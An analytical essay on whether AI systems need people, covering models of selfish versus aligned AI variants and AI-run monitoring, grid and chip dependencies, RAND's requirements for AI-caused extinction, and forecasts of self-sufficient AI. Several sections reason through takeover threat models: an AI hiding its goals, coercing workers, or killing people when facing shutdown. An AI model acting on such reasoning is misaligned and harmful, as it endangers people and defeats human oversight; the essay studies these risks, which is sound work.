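The frequency of shared failures is especially uncertain because no recorded events match the model's definition. Developers can store copies of a model in many places, so failures that threaten a whole lineage may be very rare. If such failures happened once in 1,000 generations instead of once in 50, the highest possible aligned share in the example would fall from 0.40 to 0.02. The insurance effect exists in the model, but it is too sensitive to this frequency to rely on. The argument that benefits shared by every lineage can't favour the helpful one is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how often failures happen.

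### Other models of mutual benefit

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of mutualism between people and AI, using the biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners. In its model, strong enough governance brings society to the same stable state wherever it starts. But much of the optimism comes from how the model is set up. Society has a single score that rises with safety, mutual usefulness and the ability to reverse mistakes, and falls with conflict. The equations always move society towards a higher score. No AI system can get ahead by lowering the score, so the model can't show whether selfish systems would spread. In a simpler simulation without this guarantee, AI tends to dominate if it is highly developed at the start.

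Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the relationship as a bargain and asks whether people would be better off than before AI. Suppose AI doubles what people can produce with their resources. In the model, they need half of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about them will leave them that much only if it would lose more than half of its output without them. If AI made people ten times as productive, they would need only a tenth, and a deal would be possible until the AI could produce nine-tenths of its output alone. Even when a deal is possible, an AI with much more bargaining power might give people only enough to keep them working. An AI that depended completely on people might therefore keep them alive, as in Lo and Zhao's model, but leave them poorer than before.

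Mohseni also considers competition between AI variants. If aligned variants leave people a tenth of their resources and selfish variants leave them nothing, the selfish ones spread unless penalties take at least a tenth of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of them, each penalty must take at least a fifth of the offender's resources. The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because selfish variants then weaken the monitoring as they spread. If monitors initially catch half of the selfish variants and take 80 per cent of their resources, the penalties stop containing selfish variants once these make up three-quarters of the population. Unlike Lo and Zhao, Mohseni doesn't model penalties that hit helpful systems by mistake, so a larger penalty always looks better.

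Both models treat the AI's need for people as a need for humanity in general, which Mohseni shows can be misleading. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they sell. If one group alone controlled something essential, such as the supply of advanced chips, it could demand much more, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

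## What AI systems need from people, and when they could do without them

If everyone died today, most AI systems would probably stop within a day or two, because the electricity would go off. To be better off without people, an AI would need machines that could supply everything people now supply, or it would have to survive long enough to build them.

### The first week without people

No country has ever left its power grid unattended, so estimates of how long one would last come from engineers' experience. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* goes through the main types of power station in the United States and Canada. Una, an engineer who has spent many months in control rooms, wrote it for The Straight Dope, a humorous question-and-answer column, but its reasoning about power stations is serious.

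| Power station | What would stop it | Likely time unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Lack of coal at the burners, or an unanswered alarm | 12–18 hours |
| Gas | Falling pressure in the pipeline | 1–3 days |
| Nuclear | A fault that needs an operator | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | A broken part | Days or weeks |

Without people, coal stations would fail first, because bulldozers have to keep pushing coal onto a conveyor belt and operators must respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Nuclear stations run for about 500 days between refuellings, so a fault would probably stop them long before they ran out of fuel.

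The grid would fail sooner than many of these power stations, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) explains that when one station shuts down, the voltage drops and automatic safety devices disconnect other parts of the network. More stations then shut down. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power stations went down within a few hours, even though their operators were at work. The operators kept one area in western New York running and used it to restart the rest of the grid days later. Without operators, Una expects scattered blackouts after four to six hours and a blackout across most of the United States and Canada within a day. After a week, only a few isolated sites would still have power.

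Una calls this timetable a guess, and it dates from when coal generated about half of American electricity. Coal now generates much less, which might slow the collapse slightly. But few gas-fired stations store fuel, and some pipeline controls run on electricity, so a local blackout could cut off the gas to stations elsewhere.

Data centres have backup generators, but according to National Geographic, most emergency diesel generators would last no more than a day or two without someone to refill the tank and check the oil. Cooling might fail earlier. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a broken pump can shut down a computer that still has power.

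A few AI systems might outlast the grid by running on a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls. According to a National Geographic article, a microgrid built with 2013 technology could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. The article argues for building microgrids, so the upper end of that range may be optimistic.

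With advance warning, much more of the power supply could survive. Operators could divide the grid into separate islands, so that a failure in one didn't spread to the others, and switch off areas that no longer needed electricity. Una estimates that coal stations have 45 to 60 days of fuel on site and could make it last six months or more by running at lower power. Nuclear stations could run for a year or longer, and hydroelectric ones until an essential part wore out. An AI that had months to prepare, or that kept a few thousand technicians alive, would be in a much better position than one that killed everyone overnight.

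### Why killing everyone now would be suicide

Even an AI with a reliable power supply would eventually need new chips. In a post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like ours would be committing suicide. He puts the lifetime of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI, at about five to seven years. Making a new one takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few companies, spread across different countries, can carry out each step. Much of what their engineers know isn't written down, and other companies have found it hard to copy.

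Heninger considers four objections. The AI might work out how to do everything alone, but he replies that it could not be sure without trying, so killing everyone first would risk its future on untested skills. It might test those skills beforehand, but people could much more easily notice an AI making chips or running a power grid than one lying about its goals. It might persuade or force people to do the work until it could take over, but it would need the cooperation of all the relevant experts, who are scattered around the world. An AI without long-term goals might not care about its survival, and Heninger points out that some humans commit murder-suicide.

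The reply about detection is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people would be alarmed to see an AI learning to run a chip plant. Chipmakers are already trying to automate their plants and would be pleased with an AI that could run one. An AI could let companies do the testing openly and at their own expense. Heninger's argument is stronger if the AI has to build its own industry without people's approval. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also says that people could see ordinary robot factories and attack them before they were finished. It suggests that an AI might first take power in one country, through human puppets, and build the factories there. It estimates that this might take about a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty. That seems very fast, since the new industry would have to reproduce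 a supply chain now spread across the world.

A reader of Heninger's post complained that he had missed ways around some of the obstacles because he had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. This is a reasonable criticism of his confidence, but his main point still holds, because an AI with long-term goals would be taking an unnecessary risk if it killed people before it knew it could replace them.

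### What an AI would need to cause extinction

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

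The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave places to live, such as the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and industry could produce that much.

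The researchers found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to make extinction its objective, gain control of the weapons or factories involved, and persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing. It would also have to be able to operate without people, because society would start to collapse before everyone was dead and the AI would still have to kill the survivors.

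An AI's dependence on people therefore protects the human species much better than it protects individual people. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. An AI that released such a disease and then lost power would have killed more than eight billion people without causing extinction. The greenhouse gases are a partial exception to the need for further action, because they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would continue to heat the planet after the AI had stopped working. But the AI would need a working chemical industry until it had made enough of them.

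Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or get a small group to make weapons on a false pretext. If that is right, the killing would be easier than RAND suggests. The AI would still need to survive afterwards, but it would have plenty of time to build the machines it needed to do so.

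### Living on scavenged parts

The strongest challenge to Heninger's argument is a scenario in which an AI needs neither the grid nor the chip industry, at least at first. Suppose everyone dies, but an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on one chip connected to a solar panel and can control two robots. The robots collect chips and solar panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from car parts.

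This AI would have decades to learn how to make chips. Solar panels usually last 25 to 30 years, and chips might last much longer than Heninger's five to seven years if the AI kept them cool and clean. It could also make new chips in a simpler way. The most advanced chip plants print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. Electron beams can draw patterns at least as fine with much simpler equipment, but too slowly for mass production at a price customers would pay. An AI that didn't need to sell its chips could make up for the slowness by running many of these machines at once.

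The plan works only if each robot can, on average, build more than one equally good robot before it wears out. If 1,000 robots each build 1.1 replacements, and each later generation does the same, there will be about 6,700 robots after 20 generations. At 0.9 replacements each, there will be about 120. Robots made from scrap might well be less precise than the ones that built them, which would reduce the number of replacements each robot can build over time.

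The AI also needs enough chips to control its robots. If each robot needs only a computer like the one in a self-driving car, there are plenty to scavenge. If each robot needs thousands of data-centre chips, the AI might run out long before it could make its own.

An AI that had secured a few robots and solar panels might therefore survive killing everyone. It would still be taking a risk that it could avoid by waiting. If the AI expected people to automate the chip industry within 20 years, it would have little reason to rebuild that industry from scrap. It might take the risk anyway if it thought people were about to shut it down.

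### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, Ajeya Cotra defined a point at which AI could do without people, which is when there is a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, proposed this as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, a term that people interpret in very different ways.

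Cotra's definition covers what people have built as well as what AI can do. An AI might be clever enough to run every power station, but it would not be self-sufficient if people still did the repairs and it had too few robots to take over that work in time.

The easiest part would be making more copies on existing hardware, which the AI systems could do by writing more efficient software or by training smaller models to do the same work. Once they had exhausted such improvements, they would need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers, and build data centers and power stations for the finished chips. Other robots would have to maintain everything already in use.

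An industry like this could still fail after a few decades if it ran out of some material. To continue indefinitely, AI systems would have to find substitutes for whatever became scarce, cope with the heat and pollution they produce, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would eventually require scientific knowledge well beyond what people have now.

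An AI could stop depending on people for some kinds of help while still far from fully self-sufficient. In Lo and Zhao's model, for instance, competition can stop favouring helpful AI long before AI can replace people.

### Machines and the living planet

James Lovelock, the scientist best known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the planet habitable, argued in *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would need Earth to stay cool. Since living things help cool it, he thought the machines would have good reason to protect them.

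Even if Lovelock is right that machines would need living things to keep the Earth cool, that is no reason for them to keep people. Plants, algae and microbes remove carbon dioxide from the air, while human industry adds it. A machine that valued life only for cooling the planet might prefer a world without human factories, cars and farms.

An advanced AI might not need the living planet for long either. Chips can work at temperatures that would kill a person, although they are harder to cool in hot surroundings. An AI with enough energy and materials could move its computers to colder places, shade the planet or leave it. Lovelock's argument applies more strongly to an AI that is still confined to Earth, and most of the life that such an AI would have reason to protect is not human.

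### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance of one existing within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. They discussed their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*.

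Cotra and Lee first disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make use of the bodies that factories already produce. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing is easier for a robot because it is mostly a matter of physics. But Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

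Lee worries even more about repair. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Factories making 50,000 robots a year could keep 500,000 working if each lasted ten years, but fewer than 1,000 if each lasted only a week. Making robots last longer could therefore matter as much as building more factories.

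Lee also expects the move from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of robots to take 10 to 20 years, based on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, whose small delivery robots brought lunch to people at a university in Virginia. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving taxis now work too, but it will take years to build enough of them to replace most taxi drivers.

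These examples are good evidence that robots spread slowly when they have to satisfy customers and regulators and be profitable, but weaker evidence about how fast they would spread in the AI industry's own supply chain. Cotra expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of the technology being ready, because they are less regulated and have so much to gain. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could try to do the work itself.

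The gains may be smaller in chip plants than Cotra expects, because Lee thinks machines already do most of the routine work there. He suggests the real limit is tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but have never written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. An AI would face the same difficulty unless it had already learned the missing knowledge. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of work because chip plants cannot keep up with demand. A sufficiently able AI could also learn as people do, by reading, experimenting and doing the work badly at first.

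The disagreement is largely about whether automation will arrive one job at a time. Suppose self-sufficiency depends on 20 kinds of work, each with a 95 per cent chance of full automation within ten years. If these chances are independent, the chance that machines can do all 20 is about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). If one advance in general-purpose robotics would automate all of them together, the chance is close to 95 per cent. Lee expects jobs to be automated separately, because companies will find it cheaper to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, and hire people to do the rest, than to buy a humanoid robot. Cotra expects a general advance, as happened when language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time.

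AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence in a data centre could direct laboratory research by people and robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines might make most of the present supply chain unnecessary. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that people have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in some respects, but still can't build anything that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Neither offers much evidence about this possibility, which is the main reason a forecast based on robots could greatly overestimate how long self-sufficiency will take.

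### Robots and chip plants in late 2026

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, and the number is rising. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Its count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted only 19,100 in the first half but expects about 60,000 for the whole year and half a million by 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

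If robot shipments reached half a million in 2030 and then doubled every year, the total shipped would pass 7 million in 2033 and 100 million in 2037. Cotra thinks that sustaining an AI civilisation of reasonable size would take millions of robots, so on her view there could be enough within ten years. Lee's estimate is 100 million to a billion, which would take a little longer even at this rate.

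Most of these robots don't yet do the kind of work that AI systems need. In the first half of the year, about a third were for entertainment and shows, 27 per cent were for research and producing training data, and only 12.8 per cent, or roughly 2,800 robots, were for manufacturing, according to Counterpoint figures in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses together at more than 70 per cent, but that could include robots that greet customers. IT之家 reports that factory and warehouse projects are still proofs of concept, and that Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

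Shipment figures also don't show how long the robots last. AgiBot, the largest maker, acknowledged in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype. So Lee's doubts about repair remain, even if he has underestimated how fast production can grow.

Cotra would rather track how much of the AI supply chain still needs people. Chip plants still need them partly for routine manual work. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports that even modern plants need workers to unpack products and move materials between floors, and that workers in older ones still push containers of silicon wafers around on carts. The three companies are reportedly developing a common charging system so that robots from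 different makers can take over such jobs.

Maintenance is harder to automate and "still depends heavily on engineers" (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). Samsung set up a permanent team on 1 September 2026 to develop robots for its chip plants, and maintenance will probably be the robots' first task. The project is at an early stage. Parts and procedures differ from one machine to the next, so Samsung has to standardise the work before robots can do it (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026, *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*). The company wants to make its factories autonomous by 2030.

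This supports Lee's description of the present, in which machines do the routine work and people fix the machines. But it also supports Cotra's claim that companies will try hard to automate the work people still do. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that chip plants should be easier to automate than most places, because the routes and equipment are fixed. Many quartz mines and remote power lines don't have that advantage, so an AI might still need people there long after chip plants could run without them.

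### How many people an AI would need

Before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, it could come to need only a small part of humanity. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them what to do with their hands. The AI supplies the knowledge, so it doesn't need trained engineers. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

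Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She thinks that in a heavily automated economy, with millions of robots, it might take only thousands. Lee thinks it would still take far more because the jobs are so scattered, but he doesn't know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. If an AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile and the robots there can do 99 per cent of the work, someone still has to be in Chile to do the rest. Other people have to climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables.

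These are guesses, and Cotra says she would like someone to work through the whole supply chain and count the workers. If an AI needed hundreds of millions of workers, keeping them alive and at work might take most of humanity. If it needed only tens of millions, that need would not protect most people. For example, if it needed 50 million workers and each depended on nine other people, the total would be 500 million people, or about 6 per cent of the world's population. At the same ratio, a need for 5,000 workers would bring the total to 50,000 people.

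An AI that needed only some people might still find it hard to kill the rest. A disease would also kill the workers the AI needed unless it could vaccinate or isolate them first, and the death of 94 per cent of the population could wreck the industries that the remaining 6 per cent depended on. Until it could kill selectively, the AI would probably do better to control people than to kill them. This gives the people it doesn't need some protection, but only because their deaths might endanger the workers.

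The number of people an AI needs also affects how easily it could get their help. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to control, and if enough of them stopped work, the AI's power supply or chip production might stop too. Cotra thinks a takeover becomes easier to imagine once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because an AI might need only a few people who were willing to help or could be coerced. If any able-bodied person could follow its instructions, it could also replace those who refused.

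Cotra also warns that AI systems might take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work. They would then have good reason to keep people working in power stations, but no reason to let those workers decide when to shut the stations down.

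## What biology and history show about losing a partner

The interdependence argument rests on the general claim that when two parties rely on each other, the loss of one rarely benefits the other. Species and societies have lost partners and rivals many times, so we can check how often the survivor gained. For plants and animals, gaining means surviving, growing or reproducing better, which is only roughly equivalent to an AI's success at its goals.

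### When one species loses another

Some species can't live without each other. Leafcutter ants eat only a fungus that grows inside their colonies. According to *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023), the fungus kept by the most specialised ants no longer produces spores. It therefore needs the ants as much as they need it, a relationship biologists call obligate mutualism.

Many plants depend on pollinators almost as heavily. James Rodger and colleagues (2021) collected experiments in which researchers kept pollinators away from the flowers of 1,174 plant species. They estimated that without animal pollinators, a third of flowering plant species would produce no seeds, and half would lose at least 80 per cent of their fertility.

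Dependence can also be one-sided. Lian Pin Koh and colleagues estimated in 2004 that about 6,300 species were at risk of dying out along with the endangered species they live on. These include parasites, which would die without their hosts, although the hosts would be better off without them.

Competitors often gain from each other's loss. In 1983 two ecologists separately reviewed field experiments that changed the numbers of one species to see how another responded. Thomas Schoener found competition in about 90 per cent of 164 studies. Joseph Connell, who counted individual experiments, found it in about 40 per cent of 527. Both figures probably overstate how common competition is, because ecologists tend to test species they already suspect of competing.

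On a Scottish shore, Connell removed a large species of barnacle from rocks where it had been smothering and crushing a smaller one, and more of the smaller barnacles survived. The large barnacles would have gained much less from losing the small ones, because they already won the space where the two species met and they dried out if they settled much higher up the shore. A dominant species may therefore gain little from the loss of a weak competitor, much as an AI in full control of people would gain little more from their extinction.

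Losing a predator can help some species and harm others. In the 1960s Robert Paine removed starfish from a stretch of shore in Washington State. Mussels, which the starfish had been eating, took over the rock and crowded out other species, and the number of species in the area fell from 15 to 8. Someone who knew only that the starfish ate mussels could not have predicted this, and an AI might find the effects of removing people just as hard to foresee.

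The general claim is therefore wrong about species that merely live alongside each other, since a competitor or a victim often gains when the other disappears. It is much closer to the truth for mutualists, but only while each still needs what the other supplies.

### When a partner is no longer needed

Clover gives sugar to bacteria in its roots, and the bacteria give it nitrogen in return. Fertiliser is a substitute source of nitrogen. Dylan Weese and colleagues (2015) compared bacteria from plots that researchers had fertilised for 22 years with bacteria from unfertilised plots. Clover grown with bacteria from the fertilised plots grew 17 to 30 per cent less. The bacteria had evolved to be worse partners, though the partnership survived.

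A mutualism can also break down because the need for it disappears. In East Africa, whistling-thorn acacias feed and house ants that attack browsing animals. Todd Palmer and colleagues (2008) studied trees that had been fenced off from large browsers for ten years. These trees offered the ants less nectar and fewer hollow thorns. The ants that depended on these rewards lost ground to a species that doesn't need nectar and defends the tree poorly. Trees with the new ants suffered more attacks by wood-boring beetles, grew more slowly and died at twice the rate of trees with the old ones.

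The acacias had stopped rewarding protection that they still needed against beetles. An AI could make a similar mistake if it replaced the human services it knew about and later found that it had also depended on others, though it could investigate first. But the clover example shows that a good substitute weakens cooperation even when neither side is hostile, so cooperation between AI and humans could weaken even if the AI made no mistake.

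### A web without a ranking

Richards and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They describe species as mutually dependent, with none at the top or bottom, and argue that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between them. When one species does drive another extinct, they say, it does so by competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They think AI currently does none of these things.

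Their best evidence against a ranking by intelligence comes from the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago. The spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause the extinction of three-quarters of all species, including many that were probably more intelligent than plants.

This is a good argument against treating intelligence as the cause of extinctions, but it gives people little reason to feel safe, because the plants did enormous damage without being clever or hostile, and they kept spreading. A species can also belong to a web of dependence and still do better without one of the others, as Paine's mussels did without the starfish. Whether AI would do better without people depends on the particular links between them, and those links would change if machines took over the work people do.

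### Bees and wolves

A more hopeful comparison puts people in the position of bees, which humans protect because they pollinate crops. Marcelo Aizen and colleagues estimated in 2009 that losing all pollinators would directly reduce world farm production by 3 to 8 per cent. This gives people a reason to protect pollination, but not necessarily every kind of bee. American farmers rely heavily on honeybees, which European settlers brought to the continent, while many wild species have declined. By 2013 Oklahoma had half the bumblebee species it had in 1949.

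A useful partner can still be treated badly. Beekeepers breed honeybees for traits they want, move hives by lorry, replace queens that perform badly, and substitute sugar syrup for the honey they take. An AI that treated people this way might keep a selected few and decide how they lived and bred.

Bees take little that their keepers want, because a hive lives mainly on nectar that people have no other way to gather. People, by contrast, use land and electricity that an AI could use directly. But unlike bees, people have the great advantage of a say in what their keepers would be like, because they are building the AI systems that might one day keep them.

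Ethiopian wolves benefit from a weaker species that they do not keep as livestock. They walk among herds of gelada monkeys and usually leave the young alone, although these would be easy prey. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of attempts when they hunted among geladas, compared with 25 per cent when they hunted alone. The monkeys may flush the rodents out or distract them. If the geladas disappeared, the wolves would lose this advantage.

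The wolves may also hold back because geladas punish attacks. When a wolf seized a young gelada, the adults attacked the wolf, made it drop the infant and drove it away. The geladas are therefore protected both by providing a benefit the wolves can't easily get elsewhere and by penalizing abuse. People have both kinds of protection from today's AI. But unlike a wolf, which can't build a machine to flush out rodents, an AI might find another way to get whatever people gave it.

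The forum writer who proposed the bee comparison also argues that disasters make up a small share of relations between species, since people ignore plankton, swim away from jellyfish and have nothing to do with most other species. The writer sees no reason to expect a more capable AI to be more destructive, because greater ability makes it easier to avoid or help others as well as to kill them.

But counting every species gives plankton the same weight as animals that lose their forest to farming. People are more like the forest animals, because they live where an AI would probably build its first factories and power stations. People have also driven more species to extinction as they have become more powerful, mostly without meaning to.

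### Why we don't trade with ants

Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects and checking walls for leaks, and we could not get most of this by robbing them. People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants, but Grace argues that the reason we don't wouldn't apply to AI.

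She estimates what it might cost to hire ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, so she guesses that $5 a day would be enough to attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she estimates that a small cafeteria's floor has less than 50 grams of crumbs. So a colony might clean the floor every day for $5 a day. At the $35 an hour she gives for light cleaning in the United States, $5 would buy less than nine minutes of a person's time.

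If we could tell ants even something as simple as "leave the house and we'll put a plate of honey in the garden", both sides would gain. An AI could already tell us far more than that. Grace concedes that AI systems might eventually do everything people can, which would make us less useful to them than ants could be to us. But she points out that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and she expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while.

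Several readers of her essay thought she had put too much weight on communication. One pointed out that people communicate quite well with dogs but still don't trade with them as equals. A performing dog may earn its trainer millions and get a biscuit in return, and if dogs don't behave as we want, we breed ones that do. Another reader argued that trade with ants would also require them to keep bargains and work reliably. Above all, it would require that people couldn't make a technology that did the same work with fewer resources, perhaps genetically engineered ants that ate less. A third thought that even a 1 per cent chance that an employee would try to do harm could make hiring people a bad idea for an AI.

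Grace is right about why we don't employ ants today, and the familiar saying is a poor argument that trade with AI is impossible. But her critics are right that being able to talk would not be enough to protect us. Trade with ants looks attractive mainly because we have no good machines for cleaning inside pipes. If we had them, we wouldn't pay ants the $5, even if we could talk to them. The simplest bargain she describes, "leave and we won't kill you", is also worrying for the ants, because they would lose their home. To get a larger payment, they would need something to offer or a way to retaliate.

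### What happened to working horses

Horses are the best-documented case of a partner that became replaceable. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, when farmers were already buying tractors, and fell below 3 million by 1960. The number of horses off farms fell sooner, from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

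| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

The decline in farm horses and mules sped up. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that their number fell by 44 per cent in the twenty years to 1940, or about 3 per cent a year, and by 57 per cent in the eight years to 1958, or about 10 per cent a year.

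Farmers gained a lot of land. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Horses and mules took up 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960, and most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm animals had used went to cattle. Farmers also spent about 760 million fewer hours looking after draft animals in 1944 than they had around 1920.

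These savings came with new costs. In 1955 farmers spent about $2.2 billion on buying, fuelling and repairing tractors, and they now depended on factories and oil companies instead of horses. The extra land almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices too, which hurt farmers between the wars but helped people who bought food. Still, tractors accounted for only about 6 per cent of farm production and living expenses, which Olmstead and Rhode consider a modest price for what farmers got.

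The effect of losing a partner depends as much on timing as on the size of the loss. If every horse had died in 1920, farms would have lost nearly nine-tenths of their pulling power while the country depended on them for food, and farmers would have been ruined. Instead, farms lost almost as many horses gradually over the next forty years, while their pulling power rose nearly fourfold and farmers became more productive.

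Horses and tractors worked side by side for much of that time. Early tractors could plough but could not cultivate between rows of growing crops, and a general-purpose model that could do both did not appear until 1924. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. The spread of tractors also affected the prices of horses and feed, which helps explain why comparisons of running costs found little difference between the two. A farmer in 1940 could easily have concluded that horses and tractors were natural partners, but by 1956 two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them fewer than ten days a year.

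Some owners had their horses and mules slaughtered once the carcasses were worth more than the animals' work. Between 1948 and 1958, according to Csorba, inspected plants slaughtered horses and mules for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, in numbers equal to about 40 per cent of the decline on farms. The figure for 1940 was 6 per cent.

Horse numbers later recovered somewhat. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States, almost all of them kept for recreation. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggests that people still enjoy riding because the work horses once did influenced human values. If so, horses survived in large numbers because people liked them, and an AI would have to like humans for the same thing to happen to us.

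*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) responds to readers who expect AI to replace human workers as engines replaced horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are different because engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people; because people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital; and because people own the AI and will spend some of what it earns on things other people make.

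The farm record weakens the first point. Engines were poor substitutes for horses at many tasks until engineers improved them, so the current limits of machines are weak evidence of lasting ones. The second point is a real difference, but it helps only while a person with better tools is worth more than the same tools alone. The third is the most important, but a takeover would remove it because people would no longer control what AI systems earned.

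People also have more influence over AI than horses had over the tractor, which horses did not design and could not delay or redirect. People can shape AI and may be able to shut it down. But this gives a misaligned AI a reason to act against them. Farmers had no such reason to act against horses, which were never a danger to the tractor.

### Trade and dispossession

Colonial history shows that trade can continue while the stronger side takes what the weaker side owns. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that Ricardo's law did not guarantee Europeans more wealth from trading peacefully with Native Americans than from taking their land. He says Native people's labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

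In the eighteenth century, Cherokee and Creek hunters sold British traders large numbers of deerskins. By the early nineteenth century, deer had become scarcer, and American settlers wanted the hunting grounds for farms and cotton. In an 1803 letter, President Thomas Jefferson hoped that influential Native Americans would run up debts at government trading posts and then "become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and later that decade soldiers forced most of the Cherokee out of their homeland, and thousands died.

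Further north, the fur trade gave the stronger side more reason to leave people where they were. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, bought furs from Indigenous trappers across much of what is now Canada. It had few settlers and needed people who knew the country and would go on living there. When smallpox spread across the plains in 1837, company staff vaccinated many of their trading partners. Concern for the sick probably played a part, but the company also stood to lose its suppliers.

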